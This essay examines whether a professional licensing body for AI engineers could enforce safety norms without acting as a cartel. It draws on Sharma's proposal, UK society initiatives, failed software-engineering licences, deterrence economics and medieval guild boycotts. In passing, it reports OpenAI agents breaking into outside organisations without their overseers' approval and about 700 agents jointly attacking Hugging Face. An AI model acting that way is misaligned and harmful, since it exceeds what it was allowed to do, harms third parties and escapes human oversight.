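# Can a professional body of AI engineers enforce safety norms without becoming a cartel?

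## The proposal to license AI engineers

In most countries, doctors and lawyers need a licence to practise, and the people who can grant or withdraw it are mostly members of the same profession. Since 2023, several lawyers, computer scientists and professional societies have proposed similar licensing for AI engineers, the people who design, train and test AI systems. They hope that engineers who answer to a profession as well as an employer will refuse to build or release dangerous systems.

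A professional body that can expel members from the profession gives them a strong reason to follow its rules. Without some such penalty, a code of conduct is little more than advice. But a body that decides who may work can also keep their number small, and its members then earn more because customers have nowhere else to go. Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether a body is enforcing standards or limiting competition. Even *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), by the Fordham University law professor Chinmayi Sharma, a supporter of licensing, notes that American cosmetologists need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians.

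A professional body is an association of practitioners that sets standards for its members and can discipline or expel them. Guilds were pre-industrial associations of merchants or craftsmen, usually with an exclusive legal right to practise a trade in one place. A licence is legal permission that a person must have to do certain work. Certification vouches for a person's competence but leaves uncertified people free to do the same work. In economics, rent is income above what a person would earn if anyone able to do the work could enter freely. If an engineer would earn $200,000 a year in an open field and a quota on licences raises that to $250,000, the extra $50,000 is rent. An entry barrier is a quota, fee, exam, training period or personal requirement that keeps people out of the field. A cartel is a group of sellers who agree to limit competition, among themselves or from outsiders,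 to raise their income. A safety norm is a rule about building, testing or releasing AI systems that is meant to prevent harm to the public.

Any exam is a barrier to entry, whatever its purpose, so barriers alone do not make a professional body a cartel. It matters whether the barriers keep out more people than safety requires, and who gains if they do.

### Sharma's scheme

Sharma's article is the fullest version of the proposal, which *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023) had sketched two years earlier. The scheme begins in universities. Many already offer AI degrees, with considerable overlap between courses, but very few require students to learn anything about safety, security or ethics. Sharma would make these topics compulsory.

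American states usually license occupations separately, but Sharma wants a single federal board to license AI engineers because AI systems are used across state lines. Anyone building commercial AI products would need a licence from the board, though academic and open-source research would stay exempt. The board would include both practitioners and lay people, and would first decide who counts as an AI engineer. Training a model surely counts, but compiling the training data or testing the finished model may or may not. Sharma leaves such cases to the board so that the definition can change as the work does, much as nurse practitioners now do things that only physicians once could. This flexibility would also let the board extend its own authority by defining the occupation broadly.

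The board and the professional associations would next write binding technical and ethical standards. Sharma's model for these standards is the diagnostic manual of American psychiatry, which thousands of experts spent six years preparing, with field tests and public comment. She finds existing AI guidance meager by comparison. A technical standard might require engineers to audit training data for privacy violations and bias. An ethical standard could prohibit a whole kind of product or release. For example, if the profession decided that publishing highly capable models for anyone to download was against the public interest, Meta could not order its engineers to do it.

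Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who broke the standards. A disciplinary tribunal would investigate and could impose anything from extra training or a fine to the loss of the licence. Because large teams make it hard to say who is at fault, Sharma borrows a rule from civil engineering. In 1981 the walkway of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. The main civil engineer argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part of the design. The conduct committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers disagreed, and held that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma wants one person to be responsible in the same way for an AI product, from the choice of data to the final adversarial test. The scheme would also let people harmed by careless engineering sue the engineer for malpractice,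 and courts would judge the work by the profession's customary standards.

Most plans for regulating AI target companies or finished models. Sharma prefers to target engineers, partly because choices about data, design and testing shape a system from the start, and safeguards that a company adds at the end work badly. Her leading example is the Covid-19 pandemic, when developers produced hundreds of AI tools for diagnosis and prediction within months. One review of 62 of them found none fit for clinical use, and reviewers blamed basic errors in training and testing.

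Sharma also doubts that governments know enough. They cannot match the salaries that AI companies pay, and their rules soon go out of date. Early American and European rules singled out models by how much computation went into them. She says none of the widely available models met the thresholds when the rules came in, though many were already doing harm. Large firms can also bear the cost of complying with company rules more easily than small ones, whereas an engineer can take a personal licence to a start-up.

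The remaining reason concerns loyalty. A hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would be malpractice, and Sharma thinks a licensed engineer could resist an employer in the same way. She returned to the point in October 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI had broken into outside organisations without their overseers' approval. In an interview for *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers* (Gosier, 2026), she said that a profession would let engineers "dissent from a top-down order without having to resign". Critics object that boards and executives decide what to build, and engineers carry it out. Sharma answered in 2023 that executives lack the expertise to know what is feasible or advisable, and so depend on the people who have it.

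A licence would have to do different things in each of her examples. The Covid tools failed on basic points of method, which an exam could plausibly catch. The agents of 2026 came from one of the leading laboratories, where a competence test would probably have screened out few people. A licence could have helped there only by making engineers less afraid to refuse work, or by letting a tribunal punish more kinds of conduct afterwards.

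Sharma concedes that professions tend to protect themselves, and she names three dangers. First, a profession may lower the standard that courts hold it to. In her account, American doctors did this by letting state legislatures write standards of treatment into statute, where the standards went out of date and patients could not challenge them. Second, a profession may enforce its rules weakly. State medical boards are short of staff and money, and the public often regards professional discipline as "too slow, too secret, too soft, and too self-regulated". Third, a profession may put up unjustified barriers to entry, as physicians have done where they control the licensing boards and keep physicians scarce.

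Sharma thinks all three can be avoided through measures such as lay board members and federal oversight. These remedies conflict slightly, since the government is supposed to leave the technical standards alone while closely supervising discipline and admission. She finds that the wider case against licensing relies too much on horror stories, though she does not defend licences for hair braiders.

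### Other proposals, and their legal force

In Britain, the campaign comes from the British Computer Society (BCS), the country's chartered institute for information technology. On 24 September 2026, its deputy president, Emma Logan, told a conference in Edinburgh that AI needed professional standards like those that bind doctors, "because bad medical judgment can ruin lives". As O'Sullivan reported in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (2026), she pointed to an incident in July in which about 700 OpenAI agents had worked together to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. She also cited a survey in which four out of five BCS members wanted recognised ethical training or certification.

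The BCS can already expel members, but they can keep working. Alastair Revell, its president in 2024, had promised to strip chartered status from any member at fault in the Post Office scandal, in which the Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters on the evidence of a defective accounting system. But he said in UKAuthority's *BCS advocates that unethical tech leaders should be struck off* that even then "we can't stop people from practising, because we don't regulate them". Revell wanted the government to turn chartered status into a licence to practise in fields such as AI. UKAuthority reported that, on another occasion, the society called for a licence for every technologist in a high-stakes AI role.

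BCS's later requests are more modest. Its 2025 *AI ethics and professional registrations in the UK report* recommended compulsory registration for public-sector technology posts and a public register for high-impact roles elsewhere. It drew on a YouGov survey of over 2,000 adults, 82% of whom thought people in high-impact AI roles should register and meet independent standards. BCS commissioned the survey and sells professional registration, so it has a stake in the result.

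BCS's current project is narrower still. In June 2026 the government announced a consortium, led by BCS, to develop a profession of AI assurance, the work of checking whether an AI system deserves trust, as BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* explains. The plan behind the consortium, the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from the British technology ministry (DSIT), gives it the first-year task of writing a voluntary code of ethics. The code is for people who inspect AI systems, not the engineers who build them.

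Other writers propose regulation by statute but disagree about whom it should cover. The barrister Jacob Turner and the policy specialist Tristan Goodman, writing in the Law Gazette in late 2023, would regulate everyone who develops AI systems for pay, including the salaried staff of non-profit companies. They borrow the idea from British financial services, where people are regulated according to what they do, whatever their job title. NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur (2023), in *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI*, would regulate far fewer people. They propose a new statutory professional, the "AI Architect", who must sign off certain AI systems before use, while most programmers would need no licence. The architect's duty to the public would override duties to the employer, and the law would protect architects from dismissal for fulfilling it.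 Licensing only this small group would leave most of the labour market open, but it would give each architect considerable power over what a company can release.

An oath would require much less than licensing. In *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say*, the surgeon Dana Suskind (2025) drafts a "Hinton Oath", named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. One of its promises is "I will not create tools that cannot be overseen, controlled, or reversed." Suskind offers the text as a starting point and does not propose a body to hear complaints or punish breaches. Sharma uses the word "oath" too, but she means the spirit of a profession that also has investigations and penalties.

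None of these proposals has legal force. The closest example NiFhaolain and colleagues describe is in Canada, where every province and territory reserves the title of software engineer for people with the right credentials. These rules restrict the title more than the work, which each province and territory regulates in its own way. The regulators' national umbrella body has found it hard to distinguish the practice of software engineering from ordinary software development. In 2023 Sharma put legislation first among the next steps, but in the 2026 interview she said that a licensing law would be no quick fix. She talked instead about giving engineers room to meet and share information, which is how she thinks professions develop.

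### The attempt to license software engineers

The security expert Bruce Schneier, who had read a draft of Sharma's article, wrote in *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024) that he could see the appeal of licensing but that it had never seemed feasible to him. He noted that the same debate about software engineers was decades old.

The main American test of licensing software engineers began in June 1998, when the Texas Board of Professional Engineers recognised software engineering as a discipline in which it could issue licences. The board asked for help with an exam from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a leading society of computer scientists, and the Computer Society of the IEEE, the electrical engineers' institute. The two societies had been working together since 1993 to make software engineering a profession. The ACM appointed an advisory panel, and in May 1999 its Council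 opposed licensing as premature and ineffective. In June 2000 the ACM left the societies' joint committee, arguing that the Texas request was taking over the committee's work.

Some of the reasons were particular to the place and time. The only legal way to get a licence was to become a Professional Engineer, a general status whose exams covered fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. But the ACM (2002) also had an objection that applies to AI. It argued that the public would take a licence as an authoritative statement that its holder could produce reliable software, and that too little was known for anyone to give that assurance. *Not Now, Not Like This*, a column defending the Council's decision, argued that there were no building codes for programs and that nobody knew how to write a test that would show who could be trusted to keep the public safe.

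Some members of the panel thought licensing was inevitable and wanted to help shape it, while others hoped that starting to license would itself make the field mature. Sharma takes the second view about AI. The legal scholar Bryan Choi has doubted whether a professional standard of care suits AI engineers, because the field is young and has no consensus on standards. Sharma replies that the field should professionalise for those very reasons. She argues that standards need only set a floor and that medicine and law began with crude ones. Her reply works for practices already known to be bad, such as testing a model on the wrong population. It is weaker for the most capable systems, because researchers disagree about which tests would show that a model is safe to release.

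*Not Now, Not Like This* also argued that groups funded by licensing and accreditation fees would see software as "a good growth area" and try to assert control, because traditional engineering was attracting relatively fewer people than programming. Two Canadian engineering bodies had already sued a university for running a software engineering programme outside its engineering faculty. Several Council members worried about such attempts at control, so the fear of a cartel was part of the argument from the start.

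The Texas licence had very little effect. It applied to consultants but not to engineers employed by the companies that made safety-critical systems. This kind of exemption is common in the United States, where engineers must have a licence to offer services directly to the public, but many jurisdictions exempt those who work for a company or a government body (Laplante, Kalinowski and Thornton, *A Principles and Practices Exam Specification to Support Software Engineering Licensure*). Kennedy and Vardi, two computer scientists in Houston, looked back after four years in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* (2002) and saw "practically no effect, either positive or negative". Not one student had asked them about the licence. Both had opposed it from the outset and relied on their own contacts, but the later numbers support their conclusion.

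The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) first offered a national licensing exam for software engineers in 2013. The IEEE Computer Society, the Texas engineering licensing board and two engineering societies developed it, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). The exam drew 81 candidates over five sittings, an average of about 16 per sitting, and only 19 people registered for April 2018. NCEES reviews any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings, and it dropped this one after the April 2019 sitting.

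The exam failed because nobody needed to pass it. Neither employers nor the law required the licence, so losing it would have done an engineer almost no harm, and holding it brought no extra income. The compulsory licence Sharma wants would be worth much more to its holders. It may improve safety, with tribunals punishing careless work, engineers refusing bad orders and fewer harmful systems reaching the public. It may entrench insiders, who earn more and face fewer newcomers while accidents continue as before. Or it may do both, in which case the public has to ask how much safety it gets for the extra money it pays, and whether it could get as much for less.

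## Why expulsion must cost a member something

Expulsion deters members only if membership gives them something they would otherwise go without. The American software engineering licence gave its holders no such benefit. A short calculation shows roughly how much membership has to be worth for expulsion to deter them.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose an engineer can gain a sum g, once, by breaking a safety norm. It might be a bonus for releasing a model on schedule with half the tests left undone. The chance that the professional body catches and expels the engineer is q. Expulsion would end the membership premium, w, which is the extra income a person has each year from belonging to the body. Money that arrives later is worth less today, so the engineer discounts future income at a yearly rate r. If the premium would otherwise continue indefinitely, its value today is

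w/(1 + r) + w/(1 + r)² + w/(1 + r)³ + … = w/r

The engineer would lose this amount with probability q. Someone who cares only about money, and who keeps the gain even after expulsion, will therefore obey the rule if

q × w/r ≥ g

An engineer who earns $250,000 a year as a member and could earn $200,000 outside has a premium of $50,000 a year. At a discount rate of 10%, losing that premium permanently would cost the engineer $500,000 in today's money. If the body catches and expels one violator in ten, the expected loss is $50,000, which is enough to deter any gain up to that amount. If it catches half, it can deter gains of up to $250,000. An engineer with shares in a start-up might make $2 million by getting a product out before a rival does. To deter that, a body that caught half of all violations would need a premium of $400,000 a year.

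These figures are for a career that never ends. The table shows the figures for an engineer with a limited number of working years left, at the same 10% discount rate.

| Years of premium left | Value today of $50,000 a year | Largest gain it deters if the body catches half | Yearly premium needed to deter a $2 million gain if the body catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| No end | $500,000 | $250,000 | $400,000 |
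| 20 | $426,000 | $213,000 | $470,000 |
| 5 | $190,000 | $95,000 | $1.06 million |
| 1 | $45,000 | $23,000 | $4.4 million |

The more violations a body detects, the smaller the premium it needs to deter them. Over a long career, deterring the $2 million gain takes a premium of $2 million a year if the body catches one violation in ten, but $400,000 a year if it catches half. Spending on inspectors, or on protecting people who report their colleagues, can therefore substitute for high incomes.

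Members who expect short careers are hard to deter, even if the body detects every violation. An AI engineer may plan to sell some shares and retire at forty, or may expect AI systems to take over the work soon. If such a person has five years left and a premium of $50,000, even certain expulsion would not stop them from breaking a rule for $200,000.

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) derives a similar condition for firms whose customers cannot check quality before they buy. A known closing date can destroy the firm's incentive to stay honest. Customers expect the firm to cheat in its last period, so they refuse to pay extra then. The firm therefore has nothing to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. If nobody knows the closing date, the higher price can still keep the firm honest.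 A licensed profession is less exposed to this problem because clients have to hire a member whether they trust one or not, but its oldest members still have little to lose.

The condition is only a rough guide to how people behave. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues varied how closely a firm monitored its employees during their ordinary work. Many behaved roughly as this kind of calculation predicts, but a substantial share did not respond to the monitoring at all. Whether employees responded was related to how they thought the firm treated them. Some engineers would presumably follow safety norms even if they had no premium to lose, and the penalty matters for the rest.

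An expelled member must also actually lose the premium. *The Fallen Professional*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, describes how American professionals disciplined in one state can sometimes practise in another on a clean licence. Sharma would exempt academic and open-source research. If an expelled engineer found work there at $230,000, expulsion would cost them $20,000 a year instead of $50,000, and the largest gain it could deter would fall by three-fifths.

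### Where the premium comes from

A premium can come from restricted entry, a reputation that clients pay for, or money that members post in advance. Only restricted entry requires the body to keep competent people out.

If a licensing board admits every competent applicant and asks for nothing else, newcomers will keep joining as long as members earn more than they could elsewhere. This pushes incomes down until an expelled member could earn just as much in other work. To keep incomes above that level, the board has to turn away people it knows to be competent, either with a quota or by setting standards higher than safety requires. The trading privileges of merchant guilds may have served as a bond, since a merchant who broke the rules could lose them.

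The economist Shirley Svorny has defended the arrangement for American doctors. She points out in *Licensing, Market Entry Regulation* (1997) that wrongdoers can escape fines and damages by moving their assets or going bankrupt, so the courts may be unable to impose a severe enough penalty. But a doctor cannot hide future income that depends on a licence. On this view, the profits that come from scarcity help to keep doctors honest. The same scarcity means that patients pay higher fees and some would-be doctors have to work at something else.

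In Klein and Leffler's model, every customer hears at once when a firm cheats, and nobody buys a promise of quality from it again. At ordinary competitive prices, losing those future sales doesn't deter cheating, because the firm would have made nothing extra on them. Customers therefore have to pay more than the cost of making a good product. This premium survives free entry because customers learn to distrust anyone who charges less.

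The high price attracts new firms, but they cannot win customers by charging less. They compete by spending on things that become worthless if they lose their reputation, such as advertising, a sign or a carpet cut to fit the shop. New firms stop entering when this spending has used up the extra profit. The premium is then only a normal return on the spending, which serves as collateral. Any competent firm can join by making the same investment.

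For an engineer, the investment might be years spent building a good record. Training can also be an investment of this kind. Svorny gives the example of accountants in California, who had to work long hours for low pay for two years before they could qualify. Their later income was higher partly to make up for those years, and they would lose it if they lost their licence. Such an accountant has a membership premium without necessarily collecting any rent.

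Svorny doubts that certification could do the same job, because uncertified competitors would eliminate the extra profit. This is a good objection to relying on above-normal profits, but the firms in Klein and Leffler's model earn no such profits and still have a lot to lose. They need customers who will pay for quality, however, and these may be scarce in AI safety. In the model, the customer suffers when the product is bad, but an AI engineer's client is usually an employer, and the people harmed by a careless release may be strangers. An employer in a hurry might even prefer an engineer known for not raising objections.

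A member who has posted money in advance can lose it on expulsion, whatever clients value. The idea goes back to *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974), which dealt with officials who take bribes. *Corruption Dynamics* (Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2014) summarises the argument that, if there is some chance of detecting and dismissing corrupt officials, they will cheat less to keep a pension or pay above what they would earn elsewhere. A pension is particularly useful for deterring people close to retirement, who have little salary left to lose.

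The economist Olken's *Corruption Lecture* gives the necessary extra pay as b(1 − p)/p, where b is the bribe and p the chance of detection. For a $2 million bribe and a one-in-two chance, that is $2 million. The earlier condition required the engineer to risk losing $4 million. The figure is lower here because an official whom the government catches does not get the bribe. At these odds, a professional body that could confiscate the gain would need only half as much extra pay as it would without confiscation. If it caught one violation in ten, confiscation would reduce the extra pay needed by only a tenth.

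Extra pay on this scale would be a windfall for whoever got the job. Becker and Stigler proposed selling the job for a fee equal to the extra pay. Officials then earn no more than the market wage overall, but they have a lot to lose once they have paid the fee. Anyone competent who can raise the money may enter.

A professional body could instead ask members for a deposit, which it would return with interest at retirement. A deposit of $500,000 would deter the same misconduct as a permanent premium of $50,000 a year. It would work as well in the last year of a career as in the first, and clients would not have to pay inflated fees to fund it.

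Employers nevertheless rarely ask workers for such a deposit, or bond. In the simplest economic theory, a large enough bond makes supervision almost unnecessary, yet employers spend heavily on it. Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, consider several explanations. Many workers lack the cash, though employers could still take smaller sums. Whoever holds the bond can keep the money by inventing an offence, and so has a motive to do so. Sending forfeited bonds to charity does not solve this, because the holder can still threaten forfeiture to extract favours. Courts in Britain and America have long refused to enforce penalties far larger than the harm done. Dickens and colleagues suspect that fairness matters most, because people resent harsh penalties and managers are reluctant to impose them.

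Holding back part of each year's pay would spare members from having to find the cash for a bond at the start. ProMarket's *How Financial Contracting Could Help Police Force to Manage Its Aim More* (2023) proposes this for police officers, who might forfeit the deferred pay if they failed to intervene or speak up about a colleague's misconduct. The same rule could apply to an engineer who knew a safety test had been faked and kept quiet. But a recent recruit has little deferred pay to lose, as Mehran and Tracy acknowledged about a similar plan for banks in *Performance Bonds for Bankers* (2016). Akerlof and Katz showed more generally, in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles* (1989), that pay that rises over a career is an imperfect substitute for a bond posted at the start.

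Premiums of any kind may also be an expensive way to make people keep their promises. MacLeod compared methods of enforcing contracts and concluded that neither high wages nor Klein and Leffler's mechanism is generally the most efficient. In many situations, better law or performance pay would achieve more.

### How to recognise a cartel

A body that restricts entry can always say that enforcement depends on the extra pay its members earn as a result. Outsiders can examine its rules and whom it punishes, even though they cannot see its motives.

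A cap on numbers is the clearest warning sign, because it keeps people out however competent they are. Svorny's examples include taxi permits in American cities and pharmacies in Belgium. Most boards have no explicit cap, but they can similarly restrict entry by raising the pass mark or limiting how often a candidate may retake the exam. The economist Reuben Kessel argued in 1958 that the American Medical Association (AMA) kept doctors scarce through its power to decide which medical schools counted towards a licence. Svorny's survey also includes contrary evidence from two later studies. One found that ordinary supply and demand could explain the market for medical training, and the other found that the output of medical schools rose with demand from applicants and donors.

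Rules on prices are another sign, and Kessel accused the AMA of enforcing those too, along with bans on advertising. Svorny replies that such rules may have been useful because they protected the income that a dishonest doctor would lose. Klein and Leffler describe a commercial precedent in the brewer Coors, whose unpasteurised beer had to stay cold. Coors appears to have given wholesalers exclusive territories and controlled retail prices so that its distributors earned enough to justify refrigerating the beer. But Coors would have lost sales by setting the retail price too high. Members of a profession who fix their own prices have no such reason to stop at the level that enforcement requires.

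When a board makes its requirements stricter, it commonly exempts people who already hold a licence, which is also suspicious. These people gain from the reduced competition without meeting the new standard, so they have a reason to press for still stricter ones. The exemption may sometimes be only a concession to get a reform past less-trained members. But if the old standard admitted dangerous practitioners, the exemption lets them keep practising.

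Penalties are better evidence of a cartel than caps or price rules, because caps and price rules could in principle support enforcement, while penalties for harmless conduct cannot. A cartel punishes members who undercut their colleagues and outsiders who do safe work cheaply, whereas an enforcement body punishes dangerous work. Svorny cites a study of the Antwerp Bar in the 1980s, which found that it mostly disciplined lawyers for personal failings, such as drunk driving and unpaid debts, or for improper behaviour towards the Bar, such as being slow to give it information. Discipline of this kind does little to protect clients from bad lawyering, though it isn't evidence of a cartel.

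In the deterrence condition, q is the chance of expulsion for the dangerous act itself. If q is close to zero, a premium of $400,000 a year adds almost no safety, however many members the body expels for other reasons. A body that doubles the share of violations it catches can deter equally profitable violations with half the premium. It could then admit more people, and if it kept its quota unchanged, it would find the quota hard to defend on grounds of safety.

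## How merchant guilds enforced boycotts

A body that can expel its members can also keep them united against someone more powerful than any one of them. Sharma relies on this when she expects licensed engineers to refuse an employer's orders. Medieval merchants faced a similar problem with foreign rulers, who could protect them or rob them. Some economists think merchant guilds made these rulers keep their promises by organising boycotts, in which every member refused to trade with a ruler who had broken one. Critics of this view think the guilds were mainly cartels.

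### Why one merchant's threat fails

In about 1241 a Flemish merchant in Boston, in eastern England, accused an English trader of failing to repay a loan. English merchants broke into the Flemings' lodgings, put the lender and five others in the stocks, and carried off silver cups, money and goods. *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, by the economist Avner Greif (2006), uses the attack to show what foreign merchants risked when a ruler did not protect them. King Edward I admitted in 1283 that poor protection was keeping many merchants away from England and harming the whole kingdom.

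Rulers therefore had good reason to promise foreign merchants safety. But once the merchants arrived with their goods, a ruler could save money by leaving them unprotected, or could take the goods. This created a commitment problem, in which nobody believes a powerful party's promise because that party would gain by breaking it later. Merchants could seldom punish a ruler by force, since stone castles gave the defender the advantage, so their main threat was to stay away in future.

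Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast published a model of this threat in 1994, and Greif's chapter restates it. Each year x merchants visit a city and trade goods worth f(x) in total. The city charges a tax of τ on each unit of value and spends c on protection, so an honest ruler keeps (τ − c)f(x). A ruler who leaves some of the merchants unprotected still collects the tax, and he saves their share of the protection cost. Money next year is worth δ times as much to him as money today. One mark a year, starting next year, is therefore worth

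δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ) = γ

marks today. The efficient volume of trade is the number of merchants that makes f(x) as large as possible. At that point the market has about as many goods as it can use, so one merchant more or less hardly changes the total.

Suppose that x merchants bring trade worth 200x − x² marks. Trade then peaks at 10,000 marks with 100 merchants and falls to 9,999 with 99. Let the tax be 10% of trade and the cost of protection 4%, and let δ be 0.5, which makes γ equal to 1. A ruler who neglects one of the 100 merchants saves a hundredth of his protection budget, or 4 marks. If the merchant never comes back, the ruler loses 6% of 1 mark a year, which is worth only 0.06 marks today, so he still gains by neglecting the merchant.

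Word of mouth does not help much, because if four friends leave with the cheated merchant, trade falls by 25 marks and the ruler loses only 1.5 marks a year. In the model, each merchant is a vanishingly small part of the total. The ruler's gain from cheating slightly more merchants is proportional to cf(x), and his future loss is proportional to γ(τ − c)xf′(x), where f′(x) is the trade that one more merchant adds. At the efficient volume, f′(x) is zero, so the future loss is also zero, however patient the ruler is.

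### When a joint boycott works

Now suppose that a guild tells all the merchants when it discovers an abuse, and that they all stop coming for good. A ruler who cheats everyone saves cf(x) once and loses (τ − c)f(x) in every later year. He does better to stay honest if

c ≤ γ(τ − c)

The ruler cannot escape the threat of a boycott by cheating only a few merchants. The model assumes that the guild's chance of discovering the abuse is at least as large as the share of merchants cheated. Cheating a tenth of them saves a tenth of the protection cost but carries at least a one-in-ten risk of losing all the trade.

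With a tax of 0.10 and a protection cost of 0.04, the ruler's yearly margin is 0.06. At δ = 0.5, γ is 1 and the right-hand side is 0.06, so the condition holds. The ruler would save 400 marks once and lose 600 marks a year. At δ = 0.3, γ is about 0.43 and the right-hand side is 0.026, so the condition fails. The condition simplifies to c ≤ δτ, so it holds only if this ruler values a mark next year at 0.4 marks or more today. A ruler who badly needs cash for a war may value it at less than that.

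Merchants can deter a less patient ruler by paying him more, because he then has more to lose from a boycott. At δ = 0.3, a tax of about 13.3% would be enough. His net tax revenue corresponds to the membership premium in the deterrence condition for engineers.

### Members who trade anyway

A boycott makes each remaining merchant more valuable to the city. With 50 merchants, trade in the example is worth 7,500 marks, or 150 per merchant instead of 100. A city short of goods will also treat them better, because losing even one would now hurt it. In the model, up to 50 merchants could trade safely during the boycott, protected only by their own threats to leave. The ruler would then lose only 150 marks a year, after saving 400 by cheating everyone. A boycott with this many defectors would not deter him, although a complete one would.

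Greif suggests that guilds' privileges at home discouraged merchants from breaking boycotts. A local guild commonly controlled retail trade in its own town, and only its members were exempt from tolls. In some circumstances it could also expel members. A merchant who broke a boycott abroad therefore risked losing income at home.

Under Flemish rules of 1240, a merchant from Ypres or Douai who went against the guild's decisions could no longer sell, lodge or eat with the other merchants, or load his wool and cloth with theirs. A member who ignored the ostracism had to pay a fine of 5 shillings. The fine was useful because an expelled man's friends could lose business by shunning him. But the rules covered any decision made for the common good, so they could have enforced a price agreement just as well as a boycott.

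Guilds used boycotts both to punish fraud and to protect their monopolies. In 1261 merchants from five towns, including Ghent and Ypres, agreed to stop dealing with any English wool seller who gave false weight and refused to make amends. Each town appointed a man to judge complaints. In Leicester, the guild threatened to expel members who did business with a Flemish merchant who had infringed its monopoly of the local wool trade, as Dessí and Ogilvie (2003) report in *Social Capital and Collusion*.

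### The Hansa and Bruges

Greif's main example is the Hansa, an association of merchants from north German towns. In 1252 German merchants obtained privileges in Bruges, the leading market in Flanders, where they ran an office called a Kontor. Bruges kept breaking its promises, so in 1280 the Germans moved their trade to Aardenburg, along with most of the other foreign merchants. After two years of negotiation they returned under a new agreement. Bruges then respected the rights of the other foreigners but ignored its agreement with the Germans.

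According to Greif, the Italians could discipline their merchants at home, but the Kontor could not. Any German merchant who came to Bruges could join the Kontor, which had no power over merchants elsewhere. If a merchant from Cologne arrived during a boycott, the Kontor could do little to him.

The German towns began to discipline one another in 1284. After Norwegians plundered a German ship, the towns banned exports of grain, flour, vegetables and beer to Norway and posted ships in the Danish straits to stop smugglers. According to a chronicler, the famine that followed forced the Norwegians to make amends. When Bremen refused to join the boycott, the other towns shut its merchants out of every Kontor.

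From 1307 to 1309 the Germans boycotted Bruges again, this time without the other foreigners, and won. The city kept to the new charters, and the trade of Flanders grew for about fifty years. The next serious quarrel began around 1350, when Bruges would not compensate the Germans for their losses in Flanders during the war between England and France. The Hansa's first general assembly took control of the Kontor in 1356. A boycott followed in 1358, and any town or merchant who broke it faced permanent exclusion. Bruges tried to divide its opponents by offering privileges to individual towns. Kampen, a non-member, accepted, but Cologne, a member, refused. In 1360 Bruges gave in and granted much more detailed privileges than before.

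These events fit Greif's theory, since the Germans could win alone only after their towns began punishing defectors. But they are only three boycotts of one city, and other things may have changed between 1280 and 1307, such as the Germans' share of its trade. Dessí and Ogilvie note that smugglers, some of them from Hansa towns, weakened the boycott of 1358. It still succeeded, so a large enough group could evidently tolerate some defection.

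### Whether boycotts needed expulsion

Bremen's punishment was less severe than it sounds. *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds* (2018) points out that the city's merchants traded successfully outside the Hansa for the next 74 years. Von der Fehr and Harbord, who wrote the paper, found that the Hansa often threatened exclusion but almost never used it. Historians have recorded practically no cases of a guild expelling an individual merchant for breaking a boycott. Exclusion could hurt the remaining members, because excluded merchants could keep trading and take business from them.

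An effective threat rarely has to be carried out, so the lack of expulsions proves little by itself. Bremen's success is better evidence that the threat was weak, because other towns could see that life outside the Hansa was tolerable.

*Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (von der Fehr and Harbord, 2011), an earlier version of the argument, offers another reason why merchants stayed away. Guilds usually refused to end a boycott until the ruler had compensated the merchants he had failed to protect. Suppose the ruler in the example cheats all 100 merchants and saves 400 marks, and the guild demands 800 marks before anyone returns. Because he pays a year later, at δ = 0.5 the 800 marks are worth 400 when he cheats, which cancels his gain. He will still pay, since the merchants' return brings him 600 marks that year and every year after.

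Merchants can therefore expect the ruler to settle quickly. Anyone who comes to trade during the boycott does so without the guild's protection, and the ruler cares little about losing him because the other merchants will soon be back. The ruler therefore does better to cheat him. Merchants who understand this stay away without any threat from the guild. The condition for the ruler to keep his side of the bargain is the same as before, c ≤ γ(τ − c).

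Several cases support the emphasis on compensation. The quarrel with Bruges in the 1350s was about compensation, and in 1407 the English government tried to avoid a boycott by negotiating payment for German losses to English pirates. Genoa lifted a boycott of the Persian city of Tabriz in 1344, after the ruler promised to repay what he had confiscated. The Genoese then returned and suffered robbery and murder, so a promise to pay was not always reliable.

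A boycott could also succeed without a formal guild. Around 1050 the ruler of Sicily doubled the tariff on the Maghribi traders, a group of Jewish merchants. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and he removed the increase within a year.

But boycotts did not enforce themselves, since the German towns needed ships in the Danish straits to uphold them. During a boycott of Novgorod, the penalty for smuggling was death and the loss of the goods. Genoa also policed its boycott of Tabriz. One merchant, Tommaso Gentile, fell ill on his way to China and took the shortest road home, which ran through Tabriz. His father had to explain this to the board of overseas trade, which acquitted Gentile because illness had forced the detour and he had carried no merchandise. These cases suggest that merchants were tempted to break boycotts and that their towns punished those who did, more often with direct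 penalties than by expulsion.

Von der Fehr and Harbord also question whether trade needed a guild. In the original model, a ruler who neglects the hundredth merchant saves a hundredth of the protection budget, or 4 marks. But if he saves only the cost of protecting the additional 1 mark of trade that this merchant brings, he gains 0.04 marks, less than the 0.06 marks he stands to lose, and one merchant's threat is as effective as a guild's. The original conclusion still holds when a ruler seizes goods, as in Tabriz, so the case for a guild is stronger against theft than against neglect.

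### How many members a guild would want

A guild has to decide whom to admit, even if it doesn't have to punish its members. If it protected every merchant who turned up, newcomers would keep arriving after trade had passed its efficient volume. In von der Fehr and Harbord's version of the theory, the guild therefore limits its membership and calls a boycott only when a ruler has harmed a member.

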